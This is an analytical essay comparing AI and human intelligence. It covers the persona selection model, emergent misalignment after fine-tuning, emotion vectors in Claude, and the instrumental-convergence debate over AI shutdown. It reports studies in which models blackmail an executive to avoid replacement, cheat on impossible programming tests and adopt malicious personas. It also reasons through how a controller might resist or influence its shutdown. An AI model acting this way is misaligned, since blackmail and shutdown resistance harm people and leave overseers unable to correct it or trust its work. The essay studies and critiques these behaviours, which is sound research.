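In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no single scale on which AI progresses from narrow programs to human level and beyond, though people often talk as if there were. Like Korteling and colleagues, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals, and they count it as more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. There are a great many goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to weight them.

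Whether a person or a machine ranks as more intelligent can depend on how much each skill counts. Suppose a person scores 50 for writing software and 90 for handling objects, while a machine scores 90 for software and 10 for handling objects. If both skills count equally, the person averages 70 and the machine 50. If software counts for 80% of the total, the person gets 58 and the machine 74.

In humans, different abilities tend to go together, which makes a single test score more useful. Pothos and Widdows (2026), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, note that intelligence tests predict job performance, academic success and even lifespan. But these correlations come from studies of people, and a language model can score above the human average on an IQ test without having the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in a person.

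Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours and strange to the extent that it doesn't. It can be outwardly familiar, by acting as people do, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mental processes. Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice was outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. They admit that these terms take humans as the standard, but they prefer this to a supposedly objective scale that implicitly uses the same standard.

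Like Karpathy, they expect AI to be uneven in its strengths and weaknesses, the kind of pattern that Dreyfuss and Raux's participants failed to predict. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI systems still struggled to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to perform tasks requiring manual dexterity, both of which most people do without effort. Pothos and Widdows, writing in October, mention limits in chatbots' perceptual and social awareness. These are general judgements rather than measurements of particular models. Developers are working on all of these weaknesses, so any list of them may soon be out of date, as the complaint about counting the letters in "strawberry" already is.

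One strange failure is therefore weak evidence about a system's other abilities. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but a person fooled by an optical illusion can still be highly intelligent, and we should judge machines by the same standard.

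This is a good reason not to dismiss a whole system because of one mistake, but a mistake can still reveal a lot about the ability it involves. KataGo's defeats show that it can't reliably judge certain groups of stones, though they don't show that it is bad at Go.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that people will probably keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different designs. Their argument does not establish this, because different designs are a reason to expect the gap between people and machines to vary from skill to skill, but not to expect it to favour people in any of them. If the machine in the example improved its score for handling objects from 10 to 95, it would lead by 40 points in one skill and 5 in the other. Its profile would still be uneven, but it would beat the person however we weighted the two skills.

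Pothos and Widdows discuss similar material with a different emphasis. They look for a special ingredient in human intelligence that chatbots could not have, and do not find one in psychological theories or in comparisons with animals. They conclude that chatbots are intelligent for most practical purposes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could agree, since they deny only that chatbots must be intelligent in the way we are.

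### What machines and people have in common

Minds with different designs can still arrive at some of the same ideas, as the similar abilities of birds and mammals suggest. Chess provides unusually clean evidence that machines and people can converge in this way, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's network had acquired human chess concepts, such as whether a player is in check, whether the queen is open to capture, and how freely the pieces can move. They used probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a concept from a network's internal activity. They fitted each probe on tens of thousands of positions and tested it on others.

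They could recover many of the concepts, at least in part. The predictions were usually poor at first but improved rapidly after about 32,000 training steps. The predictions were much better than those from an untrained network, so this result avoids the problem Altmeyer and colleagues demonstrated when they recovered a map from random weights. AlphaZero had apparently come to represent some of the same things as human players because those things matter in chess.

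However, AlphaZero did not become steadily more human-like. McGrath and colleagues also tested how well they could predict the older Stockfish program's measure of threats, which human experts had designed. Their predictions improved during training, then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. AlphaZero also tried different openings from those that people had played historically. A program may develop something like human understanding during training and later move away from it.

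A probe shows that information about a concept is present in a network, not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the relevant activity and see what happens. In the 2023 version of their study, Schut and colleagues strengthened the activity associated with known chess themes, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. That is better evidence that the concepts affect its moves, though it doesn't show that a grandmaster's brain uses them in the same way.

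Researchers have also found similarities between very different networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models get better, their internal representations become more alike because they are all modelling the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see is only the shadow of a deeper reality. In this analogy, a photograph of a cat and a sentence about the cat are both shadows of the same animal.

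To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and captions of the same pictures to language models. For each item, they found the ten other items that each model represented most similarly and counted how many appeared on both lists. If three of the ten matched, the item scored 0.3. With a thousand items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16, which is far above chance but still far below complete agreement.

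This measure compares which things models treat as similar, but not how the models use those similarities. A road atlas and a table of distances might show the same towns as close together, but someone planning a journey would use them differently. The comparison is also between two machines, so if they match, they may both have learned something about the world, or they may share a quirk of neural networks that people don't have.

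Other studies compare models with people directly. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues tested a language model and a model that also processes images on a task psychologists had used with people, which is to pick the odd one out of three objects, such as a dog, a wolf and a hammer. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, the researchers worked out 66 dimensions that explained each model's choices. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or a food, and they resembled those behind human choices.

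Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) used a similar task in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They found that people grouped objects mostly by what they are or what they are for, while an image-recognition network relied more on how they look, including their shape and texture. Only counting how often the network agreed with people could miss this difference, because things of the same kind often look alike. Comparing a fire engine with a tomato, which are both red but different kinds of things, would separate the two strategies better than comparing a dog with a wolf.

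The models in Du and colleagues' study had also learned from people. Human writing mentions dogs and wolves together far more often than dogs and hammers, so a model could pick up our groupings from the text without working them out for itself. Agreement between people and a language model is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than AlphaZero's discovery of chess concepts on its own.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported a structure in a language model that resembles a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In his theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at the same time without our noticing them. A few pieces of information enter a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use them, so a person can talk about them, remember them and use them in a plan.

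If a language model has a similar workspace, it resembles people in how it processes information as well as in the answers it gives. The best evidence would be that changing the workspace's contents changes many different abilities while routine processing carries on as before. Even that would not show that the model is conscious, because philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether a workspace is enough for consciousness, or even necessary for it.

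A workspace would also be harder to explain as simple copying than the object groupings are, because human writing is full of statements about dogs and wolves but contains no wiring diagram of the brain. A model might develop a workspace because any system with many specialised parts needs some way to share information between them. But people can only write about what they are aware of, one thing after another, so the human workspace may still have left traces in the text that language models learn to predict.

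## Are language models human-like because they learned from people?

The argument that machine minds will be alien rests largely on their lack of ancestors who had to find food, escape predators and punish thieves. This argument applies much better to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, than to a language model, which learned from human writing, including people's jokes, grudges and mistakes. A language model may therefore pick up human concepts, biases and characters without the evolutionary history that produced them in people.

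In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall that Descartes believed no machine could use words appropriately in endlessly varied situations, which he considered the only reliable outward sign of thought. Now that chatbots can do this, Freire and colleagues separate what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it.

A language model could resemble a person in its behaviour, its concepts or its motives, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. If a coding assistant fails a test ten times, writes "This is getting frustrating" and then cheats, it has behaved as a frustrated programmer might. A stronger claim is that the network represents frustration internally, with the same pattern of activity that it uses for frustrated people in novels, and that this pattern made it more likely to cheat. A still stronger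 claim is that the system has a human motive, such as a lasting wish not to look incompetent.

### The assistant as a character

In 2022 a writer known as janus published the essay "Simulators", which distinguished a language model from the characters that appear in its text, much as we distinguish the laws of physics from the things that obey them. The next year, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing chatbots as playing roles. One of their examples was the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object at the start. A chatbot may say it has picked one, but if the user regenerates its last answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

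In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic develop the idea into a theory of how AI assistants behave. In one of their stories, Linda asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story, a network has to keep track of what both characters know and want. Pretraining on millions of such texts enables it to produce a huge range of personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots.

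Developers then give the network the start of a script in which a user talks to an AI called the Assistant, and the network writes the Assistant's lines. In an early version of the method, researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Today companies also adjust the network's weights to make the Assistant's lines more helpful and accurate, which is called post-training. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the network can already produce. On this view, it may be sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant but a mistake to attribute them to the network, just as readers discuss Linda's plans without thinking that the page has plans.

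Companies deliberately train models to act like people in some ways. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the company trains Claude to respond warmly. But no developer has an obvious reason to train a model to claim a body. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook, and a Claude model managing a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did, so training is unlikely to have rewarded the panic.

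The characters need not be human. When Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude that goal. The opening words all but required the model to name a secret goal, so the result doesn't show that Claude had one, but it does show that a model may draw on such writing to supply a plausible one. A language model can thus act like a stereotyped machine because people have written so much about them, which makes mechanomorphism partly self-fulfilling.

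Further evidence comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite research that found a direction in several models' internal activity with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. When researchers pushed the activity toward the other end, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. This direction already existed before post-training, when it apparently distinguished helpful human characters from others.

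### When bad code makes a bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

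The persona account explains both the effect and the exceptions. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give a certain answer to a given request. Training on that answer should make the Assistant more like that character.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the network starts with a 99% expectation that the Assistant is honest and a 1% expectation that it is malicious. An honest programmer leaves a serious security hole in 1% of answers, and a malicious one in 50%. Because the malicious programmer is fifty times as likely to leave a hole, one insecure answer raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%. A second raises it to about 96%. But if the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class, both characters would write it, and the probability would stay at 1%. Real training is much slower and messier than this, and Marks and colleagues think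 it is too strong to treat fine-tuning purely as updating expectations.

Their account also covers a stranger result that doesn't involve malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. On their account, this happened because someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the insecure-code experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and blatantly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the answers, then tested the copies on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious behaviour. Training on wrong answers in any subject made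 the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones didn't. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training on wrong answers. It had some narrow faults beforehand, but it became broadly misaligned to much the same degree as the safety-trained version, so the loss of safety training doesn't seem to explain the effect. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning also produced misalignment, although a score carries far less information than a written answer. They suggest the score was enough because the network already had a representation of the bad character. The written reasoning of some of these models included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

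Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler components, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. From 2.1 million components they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then added each one separately to the activity of ordinary GPT-4o, a technique called steering. The component with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other strong components had to do with sarcasm.

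The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps of four secure-code examples each, only 0.1% of the model's answers were still misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. This quick recovery makes sense if the bad training had switched the network to another of its existing characters. However, the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the habit of writing insecure code can persist after the misaligned character is gone.

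Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the effect in four smaller models with public weights. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of a set of open-ended questions, so they were not consistently misaligned. After training on good advice about the same subjects, the rate was below 0.5%. Steering with a single component raised the rate to 62% in one model, while components chosen at random had almost no effect.

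They also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful components, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This complicates the persona account, though the account can accommodate it, since only the villainous answers are written as the Assistant's own lines and so give evidence about its character. But machine-written text may also have some other quality that causes misalignment, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

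### When human comparisons help

Marks and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider what a response implies about the character who gives it, as well as whether they like the response. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to be a bully, but praising a child for playing a bully in the school play teaches acting. Similarly, researchers have found that training a model on insecure code no longer causes broad misalignment if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

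In another example, a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions secret. Developers could train the assistant to say that it has no instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both answers protect the secret, but training the assistant to give the first rewards lying and may produce a character that lies about other things. Similarly, Marks and colleagues worry that if an assistant is trained to deny having emotions, the network might represent it as a character that has feelings and conceals them.

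Yudkowsky and Soares reject the prediction that an overworked AI will resent people, but Marks and colleagues describe how something like resentment could arise without human neural circuitry. If the network represents the Assistant as a humanlike being that people have mistreated, it may also predict what such a being would do next, including taking revenge. They therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if it deserved moral consideration, whether or not it does. In their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 has not expressed resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

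If the Assistant draws on stories about AI, more stories about well-behaved AI might improve its behavior. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text led to better-behaved assistants, while adding more descriptions of malign AI led to worse-behaved ones.

Comparisons with humans are much less useful for predicting a model's mistakes. Models that can do advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its reasoning that this was correct but answered "No", then apologised and changed its answer to yes, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues reply that the network may be trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and failing, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a scientist say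 it is 50°C.

This reply could protect the theory from almost any counterexample, since one can always blame an odd mistake on the author instead of the character. Researchers could test it by giving the network the same sum as a textbook exercise. If the network answers correctly there and fails only in the Assistant's lines, it can do the sum, and the mistake must come from how it portrays the Assistant.

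### Emotion concepts inside Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, investigated whether anything inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 underlies its emotional language. They chose 171 emotion words and, for each one, had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a long list of numbers for each emotion, called a vector, which they could compare with the network's activity on other texts.

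The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, increased activity along the "terrified" vector just before Claude's reply. The main difference among the vectors correlated with how pleasant people find the emotions (0.81), and another with how intense people find them (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't consider this pattern very surprising, since a much simpler program that tracks which words occur together might show a similar one.

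Their steering experiments are more informative. In one scenario, Claude plays an assistant called Alex at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. This rose to 72% when the researchers added a little of the "desperate" vector, and fell to zero when they added "calm" instead. They used the early version because the finished model recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

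Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects didn't depend simply on whether the mood was good or bad. A little anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger Alex revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage, as a person in a rage might well do.

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it. In one of the steered examples, the model cheated without showing any clear sign of emotion in its text, so a user who watched only for emotional language would not have connected the cheating to desperation.

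These experiments support the claim about concepts well, because they show that the network represents desperation in a way that applies across many situations and that this representation changes what the Assistant does. However, steering forces the representation's activity up or down, so its effect may be smaller in normal use.

The representations also differ from human emotions in how long they last. A frightened person usually stays frightened for a while, even after the conversation changes subject, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting activity for the Assistant. The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, and they work in much the same way whether the emotion is the Assistant's, the user's or an invented person's. The network might still recover an earlier emotion from the previous text. In the comment *how emotions affect llms*, Luo Lab, a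 neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us anything about emotion in biological brains.

### Human mistakes and human choices

Language models that learn from people's writing might also learn people's reasoning errors. Consider the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, which is easy to see if we replace roses with cats. People often accept such arguments when they already believe the conclusion. In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that language models did too.

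A language model and a person may make this mistake for different reasons. A person saves effort by checking whether the conclusion sounds right, which is often good enough. The model may have learned that people usually write true sentences after "therefore".

Human-like errors can also disappear with further training. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that OpenAI's earlier models became more prone to this kind of mistake as they got larger, but that the first ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. Those models are now old, and a new test would need unfamiliar puzzles because famous ones appear in training text with their solutions.

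It can be hard to decide whether an error is human-like. A model that has processed a well-known riddle thousands of times may give the usual answer to an altered version, for example that a kilogram of feathers weighs the same as two kilograms of steel. Marks and colleagues list such answers as un-human mistakes, but a person who wasn't listening carefully might give the same answer.

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that they trained to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. The training data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than all the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks. The team initially presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition,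 but toned down the claim in the published version.

Pirolli thinks Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether Centaur's success reflects how people think or regularities in that particular dataset. Suppose people in an experiment choose repeatedly between two slot machines and usually return to one that has just paid out. A model could predict this from the pattern alone, without representing hope, boredom or anything else that goes on in the players' minds.

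A person who hears a list of 100 digits and tries to repeat it fails because working memory is small. A language model has the whole list in its prompt, so it will fail in the same way only if it has learned to predict human forgetting. Centaur is good evidence that a language model can learn to predict people's choices over a wide range of tasks. It is weaker evidence about how human-like an ordinary assistant is, because it was trained specifically to predict those choices.

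### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting people is a different task from being a person, and often a harder one. To predict how a particular ten-year-old will misspell "necessary", a teacher has to know the right spelling, the common mistakes and something about the child, while the child only has to make the mistake. A network that predicts text written by millions of people may therefore need abilities that none of them has, and its internal workings don't have to resemble theirs.

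To play Macbeth convincingly, an actor has to understand ambition but doesn't have to want the Scottish throne. Similarly, a language model could portray a kind assistant without being kind, or a vengeful one without wanting revenge.

Marks and colleagues take the objection seriously and describe several possibilities. In the most worrying one, the network is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has alien goals and might drop the mask in an unusual situation. At the other extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. The network might also produce another human-like character who is playing the Assistant. Or it could follow the plot of a story in which a helpful AI slowly becomes corrupt, even though the Assistant has no such plan.

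They also describe a middle case in which the network learns only when to switch characters. Suppose it can produce Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to make Alice lie, or it could use Alice for most questions and Bob for questions about those Olympics. In the second case, Bob doesn't know the answer, so users are deceived even though no character is trying to deceive them.

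Marks and colleagues give a reason to doubt that training would build a shoggoth. A pretrained network can already produce characters who pursue goals, and training tends to reuse what the network already has, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They also note that Claude Opus 4.6 shows little sign of pursuing any goal outside its usual chat format. Given only the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", it treated the words as part of a data file and filled in the rest.

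But they found exceptions. In one experiment, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. The network then had to continue the user's message, which announces the result of the toss. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The same bias appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads with tails. Before post-training, the network typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. A shoggoth that shares the Assistant's preferences would explain this, but so would a storyteller who expects events to turn out as the Assistant prefers, or traits of the Assistant that carry over to other characters. The experiment is therefore evidence against a post-trained network being purely a neutral predictor, but it doesn't clearly favour any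 of the alternatives.

### Does more training make models less human-like?

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it did in AlphaZero. The more reinforcement learning developers apply to a language model, the less the model's behaviour has to depend on characters from its pretraining text. Karpathy sees this training as a layer on top of imitation. He has compared the resulting models to ghosts or spirits because they are not animals but still come from things people made.

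Marks and colleagues agree that their account may become less useful. They suggest that models might become less like characters if developers trained them for jobs unlike anything in human writing, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. They add that developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and that the persona account seems to them no worse at predicting how assistants behave. They base this on impression rather than measurement, and all three favour the account.

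The available measurements suggest that post-training changes models without replacing what they learned from people. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of the components in a post-trained network were new. Sofroniew and colleagues compared activity along the emotion vectors before and after Claude's post-training, and found correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Activity rose for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and fell for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". A gloomier character is still human-like, but the comparison used vectors for human emotions, so it could not have detected anything new and nonhuman.

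A better test would be to save copies of one model at many points during a long run of reinforcement learning, and give each copy the same unfamiliar puzzles, moral dilemmas and gambling tasks that people have done. If reinforcement learning makes models less human-like, later copies should agree less with people, and not only because they make fewer mistakes. The result might still be hard to interpret, because newer models also learn from text by and about earlier chatbots. A future assistant could become less like people and still act like a familiar character by imitating older assistants.

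### Whose motives?

There is strong evidence that language models often behave like people, and the steering experiments show that human concepts help produce some of that behaviour. It is much harder to show that a model has human motives, because a model that accurately portrays a motive can say and do the same things as one that has it.

People's motives usually persist when they change roles. A hungry actor is still hungry when he switches from playing Macbeth to playing a policeman. But a little fine-tuning can make a language model advocate enslaving people, and 35 small training steps can largely undo the change. A network with strong motives independent of its characters would probably be harder to change. The preference in the coin-toss experiment extended beyond the Assistant's lines, so some motives may belong to more than one character. But that preference appeared only after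 post-training and concerned which tasks to do, so it isn't evidence that the network inherited a human drive such as hunger or a desire for status.

The motives of the character an assistant plays can matter to the people who deal with it, even if the network has no motives. An actor playing a blackmailer sends his threats to another actor, but an assistant with access to a company's email could send them to a real executive. The executive would have the same reason to worry if the assistant only portrayed desperation as if it felt it.

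## Is the fear of AI itself a projection of human motives?

Many people fear that a sufficiently intelligent AI would try to take control from humans or refuse to let anyone switch it off. Some critics see this fear as another case of anthropomorphism. They argue that humans want power and want to stay alive, so they assume a clever machine would too.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, says that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. Because natural selection is competitive, it gave humans goals such as beating rivals. Engineers don't have to give a machine those goals. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*,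 Pinker compares the worry to a fear that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. He suggests that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar case in the 2019 Scientific American article *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argue that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the intelligence of AI systems can serve whatever goals people set, because these systems never had to survive natural selection.

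Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the most developed recent version of the argument that fear of AI is a projection of human motives. Organisms die unless they keep eating and repairing themselves, so they evolved a drive to keep themselves going. A language model produces answers for people, and none of its computation serves to maintain its electricity supply. Companies and users also favour models that are useful to them. Heylighen therefore expects AI to flatter people rather than try to rule them.

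The critics are right about some fears, such as the fear of a vengeful AI, a prediction Yudkowsky and Soares also reject. However, a fear can arise for a bad reason and still be correct. A man may fear a dog only because a different dog once bit him, but this one may bite too. The shmoos show only that a clever, self-sacrificing mind is possible, not that training will produce one.

### An argument without emotions

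The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which many people who fear AI accept. The critics infer that a machine won't have dangerous goals unless someone supplies them, while *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) infers that good goals won't appear automatically as a system gets smarter. Both inferences are reasonable, because the thesis only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers will build.

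The main reply to the critics is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would often seek the same means. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts how the computer scientist Steve Omohundro derived it in 2008 from microeconomics rather than from machine psychology. He argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Bostrom restated the argument in 2012. Applied to shutdown, and with its assumptions spelled out, it runs as follows:

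1. The system has a goal and chooses actions that it expects to further that goal.
2. Shutdown would make the system less likely to achieve the goal, as it would for many goals in many situations.
3. The system can foresee this and can do something to prevent it.
4. Nothing else the system values, such as obedience, outweighs the benefit of staying on.

The conclusion that the system will probably try to prevent its shutdown does not rest on any premise about fear, pride or a wish to rule. Deep Blue defended its king because losing the king loses the game, and *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* points out that it could behave as though it wanted to win without any passion for chess. The charge of projection therefore does not apply to this argument, which may still fail for other reasons.

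The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help many agents from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predictions of catastrophe require an even stronger claim, that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea has a goal its makers didn't intend, but it poses little threat to humanity.

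Even defenders of the argument accept part of this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its strength is not enough to make a prediction. Convergence also has exceptions. For example, an agent might want its goals changed so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes the objection that agents with different goals may also choose different means. A chess program and a traffic controller both need electricity, but only the traffic controller has a use for more road sensors.

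Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely than simple agents to pursue one goal at any cost. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can give the right answer in a conversation, but a model that does so can still act differently when it has a task to finish.

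Heylighen goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models at all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible 500-word answers, far too many for any system to evaluate one by one. An intelligent system therefore needs values to determine what is relevant. Language models learn values and knowledge together from human text, so they rarely continue a sentence in a way most people would find abhorrent. Heylighen also thinks that instrumental convergence fails because no system could compute a realistic measure of how good every outcome is.

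But a system doesn't need to evaluate every outcome to recognize that it can't finish a job after shutdown. Human text also contains the values of villains, as was clear when the models trained on insecure code became malicious. Heylighen describes an assistant that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss with. He expects training to prevent such obvious wrongs, but an assistant could do this to achieve its goal without any drive for dominance.

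### When would a traffic controller want to stay on?

A city's traffic light system can show how much the argument requires. The max pressure algorithm only compares queues, so it falls well short of those requirements. A more advanced controller would need to model its own shutdown and the traffic afterwards, plan at least as far ahead as the shutdown, and have a goal that covered the time after it. Even then, whether it did better by staying on would depend on what replaced it and how engineers had written the objective.

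Suppose drivers lose 10,000 hours a day to delay while the system is on. They would lose 12,000 hours under the city's old fixed schedule and 9,000 under a newer controller. The table shows the totals over 30 days.

| Objective to minimise | After shutdown | Total if it stays on | Total if it shuts down | Better for the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All delay in the city | Old schedule takes over | 300,000 hours | 360,000 hours | Staying on |
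| All delay in the city | Newer controller takes over | 300,000 hours | 270,000 hours | Shutting down |
| Delay recorded while the system is on | Recording stops | 300,000 hours | 0 hours | Shutting down |

If the objective covered only the next ten minutes, a shutdown planned for an hour later would not affect it. A controller that minimised all delay in the city would have a reason to resist a return to the old schedule but should favour the newer controller. People about to lose their jobs rarely feel better because their replacement is more efficient, so anyone who imagined themselves in the controller's place would probably get the second row wrong.

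*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that covers the first two rows. Under certain assumptions, an agent that can influence its own shutdown button will stop people from pressing it if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on. If it prefers what would happen after shutdown, it will press the button itself.

The controller also needs some way to act on its preference. If it can only choose which road gets a green light, it can't refuse a shutdown, though it might influence the engineers' decision through the traffic. Reinforcement learning could teach it to do this even if it has no foresight. If handling the lights in a certain way led engineers to keep it running longer during training, and the extra time earned it more reward, training would have strengthened that behaviour.

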